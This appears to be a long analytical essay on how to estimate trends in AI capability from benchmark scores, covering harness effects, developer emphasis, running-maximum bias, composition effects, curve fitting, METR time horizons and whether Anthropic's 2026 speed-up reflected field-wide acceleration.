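Tuning models to the benchmarks also inflates scores, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do it more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind closed models in general ability than their scores imply, and the estimated average lag of four months is too short.

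The software around a model also affects its score. To take most modern tests, a model needs a program, often called a *harness*, that gives it the task, passes on its actions and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. Ho and colleagues note that Epoch AI runs its own evaluations with consistent set-ups, while scores collected from elsewhere generally come from varying ones.

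The harness can greatly affect a model's score. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, tried GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9 percent on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, the two scores would correspond to capabilities 30 points apart.

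ARC Prize treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with other developers' models. That is the right choice for ranking models or measuring a trend, because running only OpenAI's model with its preferred software would give it an advantage over rivals tested without theirs. The higher figure is still informative, since someone who uses Astra through OpenAI's products may get those features, and better software around a model is a real improvement. A forecaster who wants to include such improvements has to include them for every developer and at every date.

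METR published three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and did not consider them robust. The choice of which one to plot affects how fast OpenAI appears to be progressing, and readers of a chart that shows only one can't see that a choice was made.

### Coding, mathematics and science

Combining benchmark scores into one number loses information, even when the scores are accurate. Ho and colleagues checked where their curves predicted poorly and found that several Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, and worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The researchers called this weak evidence that the companies emphasise different abilities. They also cited an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two dimensions explained most of the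 variation in benchmark scores. One was general capability, and he named the other "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

The contrast was still there in September 2026, when Lee compared the models' overall scores with their scores in particular subjects. Astra led overall, with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, with 167 to Astra's 164, so which company had the best model depended on the task.

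A single score can hide opposite changes in different subjects. Suppose Cedar's old model scored 160 in mathematics and 150 in software, and its new one scores 153 and 163. The new model is much better at software and worse at mathematics, but if the two subjects count equally, Cedar's overall score rises from 155 to 158, which looks like a modest general improvement.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* scores models separately on mathematics and software, so it can show a shift like Cedar's. It can't show whether the whole field is improving faster in one subject than in the other, because Epoch AI scales every subject to rise at the same overall pace.

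Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, tried to track developers' emphasis using only two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified for coding and GPQA Diamond for science. The data cover 34 models from ten developers, released between June 2024 and March 2026. Amin fitted a straight line through the scores:

*expected GPQA score = 46.4 + 0.513 × SWE-bench score*

The difference between a model's actual GPQA score and the score expected from its coding result indicates its relative emphasis on science and coding. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 on coding and 91.3 on GPQA. The line predicts a GPQA score of 87.9, so the model scored 3.4 points higher than expected.

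On this measure, Google's main models averaged 5.5 points above the line and Anthropic's averaged 6.9 below it, with OpenAI and DeepSeek in between. Some developers' positions also appeared to shift between models. DeepSeek went from 11.2 points above the line with V2.5 to 4.7 below it with V3.2. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below the line, while Opus 4.6 was above it.

These differences are relative to a trend in which both abilities rise together. The correlation between the two scores is 0.72, so models that are better at coding are usually better at science too. Amin describes the two abilities as cooperating, but the correlation doesn't show that training a model to code makes it better at science. Newer models tend to beat older ones at almost everything, and that alone would produce a strong correlation.

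Thirty-four models are enough to establish that the scores usually rise together, but too few to support most of the finer claims. The line's predictions have a 95 percent margin of 16.2 points either way. Sonnet 4.6 is the furthest below the line but is still within that margin. Five models released after the data ended also fell within it. Amin counts this in the method's favour, but the test was easy to pass, since any science score from 71 to 100 would have been close enough for a model that scores 80 on coding.

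Differences in test settings can also look like differences in company strategy. Giving GPT-5.4 more computing power to answer moved it 7.8 points towards science, further than Anthropic's average distance from the line. Most of the scores came from the developers, who don't all use the same settings. Sonnet is also a smaller, cheaper line than Opus, so the difference between Anthropic's two 4.6 models may reflect their size more than any change in strategy.

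Amin attributes DeepSeek's shift to *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, and Anthropic's swings to later stages that are easier to reverse. Two scores per model can't distinguish those causes, and Amin concedes that the measure only describes a model's position. The estimates of how much science scores rise with coding scores at each company are just as weakly supported. They range from 1.15 points of science per point of coding at Google to 0.23 at DeepSeek, and each is based on four to ten models.

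Anthropic's lean towards coding is the best-supported of these findings, because Ho and colleagues, Burnham and Lee all found something similar with many more benchmarks. It matters most for forecasters who rely on time horizons, which METR measures mainly on software and related technical tasks. If a developer moves its effort from mathematics to coding, its models' time horizons can grow faster while its overall rate of improvement stays the same. Someone who followed only those time horizons could easily mistake the change for faster progress in AI as a whole.

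## How is a field-wide trend estimated from many developers' releases?

Even when every model has a score on the same scale, a forecaster has to decide which scores represent "the field". The choice affects the estimated trend because the best model, the leading group and the typical developer can improve at different speeds.

The public frontier is the natural target for questions about what the most capable available model can do. An average of the top few developers' best models describes the leading group, and depends less on one company's luck. To estimate how much developers typically improve, a forecaster can fit a model with *developer effects*:

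*y_it = f(t) + a_i + e_it*

Here *y_it* is the best score of developer *i* at date *t*, and *f(t)* is the progress all developers share. The developer effect *a_i* is developer *i*'s lasting lead or deficit, and *e_it* is whatever remains. Of the three targets, *f(t)* comes closest to the common component of progress.

The September scores from Epoch AI give these figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the only companies to have led its index since GPT-4:

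| Best released score | End of 2024 | Mid-2025 | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 142.7 | 147.5 | 155.1 | 161.7 |
| Anthropic | 134.3 | 143.0 | 150.0 | 162.5 |
| Google | 135.2 | 145.8 | 153.1 | 154.6 |
| Public frontier | 142.7 | 147.5 | 155.1 | 162.5 |
| Average of the three | 137.4 | 145.5 | 152.7 | 159.6 |

A straight line through the public frontier rises by 13.4 points a year. With a straight line for *f(t)*, the developer-effects model gives a faster rate:

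*score = 137.7 + 14.8 × years since the end of 2024 + developer effect*

The developer effects are +3.0 for OpenAI, −1.3 for Anthropic and −1.6 for Google. The shared trend is steeper than the frontier because Anthropic and Google started more than seven points behind OpenAI, and Anthropic closed the gap. Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. A forecaster who extends the frontier at 14.8 points a year assumes that the leader will improve as fast as companies that were catching up with it.

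The model also assumes that each company's lead or deficit stays constant, which wasn't true of these three. By mid-2026 Anthropic was 4.0 points above its fitted line and Google was 3.6 points below its own, and the model can only treat those differences as residuals.

When every developer has a score at every date, as here, the developer-effects model and the simple average give the same rate. They differ when companies enter or leave the data. Suppose the table had included Meta only from mid-2026, when its best model scored 152.6. Adding Meta would have lowered the mid-2026 average from 159.6 to 157.8 and reduced the gain over the last half-year from 6.9 points to 5.1, even though no company had got worse. In the developer-effects model, a company with only one score has no influence on the trend, because its own effect accounts for the whole difference between its score and the trend.

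### The bias in a running maximum

Most published trends follow the public frontier, and so rely on a running maximum. Every score includes some error, and the model that sets a record is more likely than the others to have been lucky. If several equally capable models each get a score, the highest score will tend to overstate how good they are. With independent, normally distributed errors, the size of the overstatement depends on the number of models:

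| Number of models | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | With a standard deviation of 2 ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1 points |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.8 points |

An error of two points is realistic for a leading model, because Epoch AI's 90 percent range for GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.0 to 164.9, implies a standard deviation of about 1.8.

Overstating the frontier by a constant amount doesn't change the trend. If four comparable developers compete every year, the frontier is always about two points too high. But if their number doubles to eight over a year, the frontier rises 0.8 points even when no developer improves.

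Noise can also raise the record when the number of developers stays the same. Suppose models stop improving, but developers still release two equally good ones every quarter. The expected record is 1.1 points above their true level after one quarter, 2.1 after two and 2.8 after four. An observer would see gradually slowing progress when there had been none. Real progress limits this problem. At 14 points a year, the field takes about seven weeks to catch up with a record that is two points too high.

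More competitors can also produce a real rise in the frontier. Developers differ in their methods, budgets and luck, so the best model from eight developers will usually be better than the best from four. If their true capabilities have a standard deviation of four points, going from four developers to eight raises the frontier by 1.6 points, or about six weeks of progress at the recent rate. Customers do get a better model, but the typical developer isn't improving any faster, and the extra gain ends when the number of developers stops growing.

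A model that sets a record by luck may lose its place when more test results arrive. In the edition of its index covering models up to December 2025, Epoch AI ranked Gemini 3 Pro first with 154.0, two points ahead of GPT-5.2. By September 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had fallen to 153.1 and GPT-5.2 had risen to 153.3.

### When the mix of companies changes

A field-wide total can start growing faster even if no company does. This is a *composition effect*, a change in a total or average caused by a change in which developers make it up. Benjamin Todd gives an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, using the combined revenue of leading AI companies. He leaves out Google's Gemini because its revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

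On a chart, this looks like an industry gathering speed. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The growth of a total is an average of the companies' growth, weighted by their shares at the start of the period:

*total growth = OpenAI's share × OpenAI's growth + Anthropic's share × Anthropic's growth*

The table below shows what happens if OpenAI's revenue starts at 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic's starts at 10 and grows tenfold every year.

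| Year | OpenAI's revenue | Anthropic's revenue | Anthropic's share | Growth of the total over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 4.2-fold |
| 1 | 315 | 100 | 24% | 5.1-fold |
| 2 | 1,103 | 1,000 | 48% | 6.6-fold |
| 3 | 3,859 | 10,000 | 72% | 8.2-fold |

The total's growth rate almost doubles, though each company's rate stays the same. Given enough time, the total would grow at Anthropic's rate, because Anthropic would make up nearly all of it.

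The composition effect explains much of the real increase, but probably not all of it. At these constant rates, the total would grow 8-fold only if Anthropic began with 69 percent of it. Todd describes Anthropic as having just caught up with OpenAI, and equal shares would give about 6.8-fold growth. Anthropic's own revenue growth had also jumped, to an annual rate of 81-fold in the first quarter of 2026, which Todd thinks the company can't sustain because there isn't enough computing power.

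Todd thinks the important question is whether Anthropic will keep growing tenfold a year once it has most of the revenue, or slow to OpenAI's rate because it has few OpenAI customers left to win. Continued tenfold growth would be a real acceleration for the industry. Revenue up to early 2026 fits both possibilities.

The public frontier can speed up even when no developer does. Suppose Alder's best model scores 150 and improves by 12 points a year, while Birch's scores 144 and improves by 18. Alder sets the frontier for the first year. Then Birch overtakes it, and the frontier's rate jumps from 12 to 18 points a year, a slope ratio of 1.5. Plotting a separate line for each developer would make the cause obvious, which a chart of only record-setting models would hide.

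### Leaving out a whole developer

Analysts often use a *bootstrap* to estimate how uncertain a trend is. They draw a new dataset at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, fit the trend again, and do this hundreds or thousands of times. The spread of the results indicates how much the trend depends on which data happened to be available. Epoch AI did this for its estimate of when progress sped up, resampling individual models from its list.

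Drawing individual models treats each one as a separate piece of evidence. But models from the same developer share staff, data and methods, so their scores tend to be high or low together. If the errors of *m* models have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, then for estimating an average they contain only as much information as this many independent models:

*m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

Ten models with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide less information than two independent models. A bootstrap that treats the ten as independent will make the trend look more certain than it is.

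A company's other models can also make up for one that a random draw omits. If a draw omits the original GPT-4 of March 2023, it will usually still contain the June version, so OpenAI will still lead that summer, though by less than a point once Anthropic released Claude Instant in August. A draw of individual models will almost never omit OpenAI altogether. If whole developers are drawn instead, each with all its models, and there are eight developers, about a third of the draws will omit any given one.

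Removing OpenAI makes a large difference to the apparent speed-up in 2024. In Epoch AI's September table, the frontier looks like this with and without its models:

| | Mid-2023 | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public frontier | 126.2 | 130.0 | 147.5 | 162.5 |
| Gain over the year | | 3.8 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| Frontier without OpenAI | 114.7 | 130.0 | 145.8 | 162.5 |
| Gain over the year | | 15.3 | 15.8 | 16.6 |

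The yearly gain more than quadruples after mid-2024 if OpenAI is included, but hardly changes if it is left out. GPT-4 was so far ahead in 2023 that the other developers could improve by 15 points while the public frontier rose by less than four.

The comparison depends heavily on one uncertain score, the 114.7 for Google's PaLM 2-L, which could be anywhere from 106 to 127. Anthropic released Claude 2, which scored 119.5, on 11 July 2023. If each year starts on that date instead, the gains without OpenAI are 10.5, 16.9 and 15.6 points, so there is a speed-up after all, but a much smaller one.

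Something may have changed even though the followers kept a steady pace. In the first year they were catching up with results that OpenAI had already shown to be possible, and catch-up growth normally slows when the gap closes. Theirs didn't, which suggests that something had made progress at the frontier easier. Still, the size of the 2024 acceleration depends heavily on one company's early lead, and a bootstrap over models would barely show that. A bootstrap over developers has only a handful of companies to sample from, so it is simpler to leave out one developer at a time and report each result.

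### Straight, broken and separate lines

The next choice is the shape of the trend. A straight line assumes a constant rate of progress:

*score = a + bt*

A *broken* line allows the rate to change once, at a date *T*:

*score = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T)*

The two segments meet at the break, *T*. The slope is *b* before it and *b + c* after it, so the slope ratio is *(b + c)/b*. A forecaster can instead fit separate lines to two kinds of model, such as reasoning models and the rest. These lines don't have to meet, so they allow for a sudden jump as well as a change in slope.

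Epoch AI fitted a broken line to models from December 2021 to December 2025. Of the 149 models in that period, 17 set a record. It tried 5,000 possible break dates and kept the one that left the smallest squared errors, which was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The bootstrap gave these 90 percent ranges:

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90 percent range |
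|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more freedom, so Epoch AI compared them using AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the broken line, with AIC implying odds of 13.5 to 1 and BIC 5.7 to 1. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the record-setters 2,000 times, the broken line scored better about 90 percent of the time on AIC and 80 percent on BIC. This is decent evidence of a speed-up, though probably a little weaker than it looks, because both scores count the break date as a single extra parameter, while searching 5,000 dates gives many chances to find one that happens to fit the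 noise.

The estimated break came five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, and the entire 90 percent range falls before that release. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because the early date may result from fitting a broken line, which can't jump. If scores jumped in September 2024, the steep segment would have to begin earlier to reach the new level in time. Epoch AI's later analysis, which fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models, does show a jump, with the reasoning line 4.7 points higher on the day of the release.

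Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves by how well they predicted scores that hadn't been used to fit them. Its researchers fitted each curve to the scores of early AI models, used it to predict the scores of later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. Their main measure was the average error over the following six months. A curve that merely follows the noise in old data predicts poorly, because the noise in new data is different.

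The eight curves included the straight, broken and separate lines and five smooth curves that bend upwards, ranging from a gentle logarithmic bend to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The researchers tried them on four measures of capability. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. They built the third from several mathematics tests and the fourth from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

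The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across these three measures. Reasoning models had a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the data were not enough to determine whether progress had moved to a faster steady rate or was still accelerating. Forecasts based on these two possibilities would be similar for the next few months but differ greatly over the next few years.

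Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Models taking that test get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused on this kind of work in recent training. The WeirdML data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

The results held up under four ways of preparing the data. The first used only record-setting models. The second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which avoids the bias of picking record-setters. The other two gave every day its own data point, either by carrying the last record forward or by drawing a line between one record and the next. Using daily points prevents a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

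There are two reasons for caution about the agreement between the three measures. First, they overlap, because all of them lean towards mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up elsewhere. Second, the researchers chose to separate reasoning models from the rest after seeing how well reasoning models had done. Although the curves were fitted without future scores in the test, the researchers' knowledge of those scores could have influenced which curves they tried.

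In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted the line for reasoning models to 13 record-setters, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The line rises 14 points a year, and all 13 models lie within 2.2 points of it. Extending the line for non-reasoning models to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, almost 19 points below Fable 5's.

The difference between 15.5 points a year after the break and 14 since the first reasoning models isn't evidence of a slowdown. The estimates start at different dates and use different editions of the index, and 14 is within the earlier range of 13 to 18.

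### The frontier in November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released between 9 and 18 November 2026, has an ECI score of 174. Epoch AI had extended its September trend to the end of the year, with a range that should contain the next record-setting model 90 percent of the time. In mid-November, the trend line is at 168 and the range is about 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2 is six points above the line, at the top of the range, and nearly three times as far from the line as the farthest of the 13 models used to fit it.

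However, Epoch AI fitted the trend to the September edition of its scores and calculated Fable 5.2's score of 174 for a later edition, using a newer Bayesian method. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by three points between the two editions. If Fable 5.2's score is inflated by the same amount, it would have been about 171 on the September scale, well inside the range.

GPT-5 allows a rough comparison between the two editions, because it is one of the models that fix the scale and should score 150 in both. In the November edition, the frontier rose 24 points from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Fable 5.2, or about 19 points a year. In the September edition, it rose 15 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5. But a rate measured between two launches is highest on the day of the second launch, so part of the difference comes from timing. A proper comparison would require refitting the whole trend to the November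 scores.

The frontier may also have moved again. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and in early December Zvi called it the latest frontier model, though he thought it had become less useful in many ways and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. A high ECI score for GPT-6.2 Astra would show that Fable 5.2 was not a one-off. A score near 170 would leave the record with Anthropic and give little evidence about whether the trend had changed.

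### METR's time horizons

METR's chart of time horizons is the best-known trend that covers several developers. Its doubling time has shortened in recent years. In the original series, which Epoch AI reproduces, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, o1-preview 22 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 just under five hours. The horizon therefore doubled about every nine months from GPT-4 to o1-preview, and about every four months from o1-preview to Opus 4.5. Epoch AI fitted a trend line whose slope could change and found a milder speed-up of 40 percent, starting in October 2024.

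The recent rate is very uncertain, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the newest models. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty. Even if o1-preview's horizon were known exactly, the doubling time since its release could be from two and a half months to more than six.

The next record was even less precise. In April 2026, the journalist Timothy B. Lee pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier, but that the estimate ranged from 5 to 66 hours. At the low end, it would not have set a record. David Rein of METR wrote at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical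 artefact.

METR also chooses which models to measure. When it enlarged its task set in January 2026, METR (2026) calculated new horizons for only 14 of the 33 models in its original series. Some of the rest were no longer available or would have needed different software to run. METR left out others because they were far from the frontier when released and so were unlikely to affect the trend.

Leaving out weak models has little effect on a trend that follows only the frontier, but it would badly distort a model with developer effects. A company that appears in the data only when it has a strong release will look closer to the leaders than it usually is. METR's chart is therefore much better evidence about the public frontier than about the typical developer.

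On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update intended to address the shortage of hard tasks. It evaluated public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

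Models did much worse on work that requires judgement. In one task, they had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's researchers scored the proposals and found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the magazine that he welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but that a fuller understanding would take much more work, Newsroom America reports.

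These results limit what researchers can assume the exponential trend covers, but they don't measure how fast models are improving at judgement. When every proposal fails, a model that came close gets the same score as one that was far off. To estimate a trend, researchers would need a finer scale or several generations of models with at least some successes.

The longer tasks may also introduce a new kind of error, because the times people need to complete them are estimates. Suppose the estimates for all the longest tasks are twice the true times. Models that can do those tasks would then get horizons up to twice as long as they should, while the horizons of older models, which depend on shorter tasks, would barely change. At the recent pace, horizons double in four months, so the chart would show a false acceleration worth up to four months of progress.

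### Is the growth exponential?

Even with perfect measurements, whether progress looks exponential depends as much on the scale as on the progress itself. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good y-axis. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, but one more unit on a measure of AI is never guaranteed to be the same amount of extra capability. He concludes that claims about exponential growth, or about models being big leaps or small steps, need a kind of scale that AI capability lacks.

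The two main measures, the ECI and the time horizon, illustrate his point. The frontier rises linearly on the ECI, at 14 points a year. If five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, 14 points are 2.8 doublings, so the time horizon grows exponentially, by a factor of about seven each year.

Changing the scale doesn't affect the order in which developers reach a given level, or the number of months between them, as long as the new scale still ranks models correctly. But it can change the ratio of two slopes, because stretching the lower part of the ECI scale could make progress before 2024 look as fast as progress since. Lewis's argument therefore weakens the claim that AI progress has nearly doubled in speed far more than it weakens the claim that Chinese developers trail American ones by several months.

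Time horizons are still meaningful despite his argument, because an hour of human work is a real quantity. Someone who wants to know when a model could do a week-long task can extend METR's trend without deciding whether that task is seven times as "hard" as a day-long one. But that forecast is about the length of tasks like METR's, not capability in general.

Another objection accepts the scale and disputes the curve. Growth towards a ceiling follows an S-shaped path that looks exponential at first:

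*growth rate = r × (1 − horizon / ceiling)*

When the horizon is a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only a tenth. A horizon that would otherwise double three times in a year would grow about 6.5-fold that year instead of 8-fold. That difference is too small to detect when the range for a single model, Opus 4.6, spans a factor of 13. The data collected so far would therefore look almost the same whether the ceiling is distant or doesn't exist. But they make a ceiling close to current horizons unlikely, because growth would already have slowed sharply.

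Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves doesn't resolve this objection, because none of the eight levels off towards a ceiling. The broken line could have shown a slowdown that had already happened, but Epoch AI designed the study to test whether progress had sped up. The faster growth it found is compatible with an S-curve whose steepest part is still to come or has only just begun.

Critics also question whether METR's tasks resemble real work. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. METR itself has acknowledged that its tasks differ from real work in that all can be scored automatically, none involves working or competing with others, and few punish mistakes. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the chart's authors has replied to methodological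 critics and believes the central findings hold up.

The effect of these faults on the trend depends on whether they are the same across all tasks. If METR's testers were all half as fast as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would still be right. If the long tasks are less realistic than the short ones, the doubling time is wrong too, because recent models' horizons depend mostly on the long tasks. Witkin's objections therefore weaken claims about what a model can do today more than they weaken the exponential trend, unless the faults grow with task length.

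Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the growth rate is wrong as well. He uses internal OpenAI and Google figures on how often AI succeeds at tasks their researchers give it. Tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after he adjusts OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's data are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR's human times are for a skilled newcomer, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster.

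A constant 33-fold gap would amount to only five doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the chart's recent pace. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal task length rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. But researchers may have given the models harder and vaguer work as the models improved, which would hold down the success rate at any given length. METR's tasks are less realistic, but they stay the same for every model. Google has published figures for only one period, so Naam's evidence that real-world progress is slower than the field's trend comes from OpenAI alone.

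## Did Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 show that the whole field had sped up?

The best evidence that progress has sped up comes from a single company, as does Naam's evidence for slower progress. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had begun to improve faster. In November, after eleven weeks with the company's internal records, METR concluded that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled.

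### Two lines through Anthropic's models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model it offered only to selected organisations that spring, contains a new test for acceleration. It uses AECI, the company's internal version of the ECI. Anthropic took each model's highest score across its settings for thinking time and effort, and dropped any model that hadn't beaten the company's previous best. It then picked one of the remaining models as a breakpoint, fitted a straight line to the scores on each side, and divided the later slope by the earlier one:

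*slope ratio = points per year after the breakpoint ÷ points per year before it*

A ratio of 1 means a steady pace, and a ratio of 2 means the pace doubled. Anthropic used each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint in turn and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

The ratios differ so much because few models come after each breakpoint, and one unusually good model steepens a short line more than a long one. Suppose Birch releases a model every three months and gains one point a month, until its newest model lands five points above the old trend. If we draw the later line straight from the breakpoint to the newest model, we get:

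| Breakpoint | Months to newest model | Gain | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model back | 3 | 8 points | 2.7 |
| Two models back | 6 | 11 points | 1.8 |
| Three models back | 9 | 14 points | 1.6 |

All three ratios describe the same five-point surprise. In general, if the newest model is *m* months of ordinary progress ahead of the old trend, and the breakpoint was *w* months earlier, then

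*slope ratio = 1 + m / w*

Anthropic's fit also takes account of the models between the breakpoint and the newest one, so its ratios don't follow this formula exactly.

The formula suggests a test for distinguishing a single jump from a lasting change of pace. After a jump, *m* stays the same while *w* grows, so the ratio moves back towards 1. If a developer has doubled its pace, *m* grows as fast as *w*, and the ratio stays at 2. Nobody could apply this test in April because Mythos Preview had no successors yet.

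The model's score was also imprecise because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy to measure such a strong model well. To estimate the error, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks, and the resulting error bars were large. They account for uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks but not from the small number of models, which matters at least as much when estimating a slope. Anthropic wrote that it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue.

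### Why Anthropic credited its researchers

The cause of the improvement mattered to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to compress two years of progress into one. A slope ratio of 2 could be a sign that a model had crossed it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not. It had interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said AI had not helped them much. Anthropic called these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive.

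Even if AI had caused the bend in the trend, Mythos Preview would not have been responsible. Only older, weaker models could have helped build it, and its own effect on research would appear only in later models.

Anthropic also asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than having no AI at all. The average answer (a geometric mean) was about fourfold. But experiments need computing power as well as people, and Anthropic estimated that staff would need roughly ten times that boost to double overall progress. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' output, these figures imply that

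*progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^0.19*

since 40^0.19 is about 2. A fourfold boost then speeds up progress by only 1.3 times. The exponent is a rough inference from two round numbers, but it explains how Anthropic could believe its staff's reports and still deny that AI had doubled its pace.

Some employees claimed early on that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and that in some cases the model had carried out an approach a person had specified. In a separate survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

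### A jump or a new pace?

Even if Anthropic was right about the cause, the steeper slope had at least four possible explanations, which implied different futures:

| Explanation | What later models should do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace has changed | Keep pulling away from the old trend |
| Mythos Preview's score was a fluke | Return to the old trend |
| Anthropic was catching up | Rise quickly, then match the public frontier's pace |
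| Anthropic built a larger model | Stay above the old trend but run parallel to it |

Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, fell on the earlier trend. We would expect this if the acceleration was a fluke, but a larger model could explain it almost as well, because Mythos was a new line above Opus. The Opus models could have kept their old pace while the new line started from a higher level. Anthropic's own method counts only record scores, so it would exclude Opus 4.7, which scored below Mythos Preview.

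Epoch AI's September scores allow a check on public models. Fable, the public version of Mythos, makes almost all the difference to Anthropic's pace in the first half of 2026:

| Step | Days | Gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (22 May 2025) to Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 186 | 7.0 | 13.7 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026) | 185 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 (9 June 2026) | 197 | 12.5 | 23.2 |

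Within the Opus line, the slope ratio is 1.1, which is no real change. With Fable 5 as the endpoint, it is 1.7. Someone who saw only these public models could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had added a bigger model to its range and was otherwise improving at the same rate as before.

Ramez Naam reached a related conclusion by placing Mythos on a chart of the public ECI, where it fell close to the trend. A commenter on Todd's blog objected to treating this as independent evidence, because Naam had converted Anthropic's AECI scores to the public scale. Naam's chart and Anthropic's therefore use the same data.

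A linear conversion of AECI scores changes the slopes before and after the breakpoint by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Mythos Preview could therefore be near trend on Naam's chart and above trend on Anthropic's only if the two trends were different. Naam's conversion made it possible to compare Mythos with OpenAI's and Google's models, while Anthropic had compared it only with earlier Claude models. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's best public model was five points behind the frontier. A model that closed such a gap would be a large gain for Anthropic but an ordinary one for the field. Naam's chart is thus mild evidence that Anthropic was catching up, but it is not evidence that Anthropic's pace was unchanged.

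### METR's assessment

On 22 September, before its long assessment ended, METR (2026) published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. METR examined whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during the model's development, and whether the new model would do so. It had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a speed contest in training a small language model. According to Zvi, the system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

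The longer assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. In addition to model scores and training compute, METR saw Anthropic's records of staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents, and which employees had contributed to which advances. It worked closely with two Anthropic researchers whom it considered the best informed about the company's pace. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it thought too sensitive to share even with METR.

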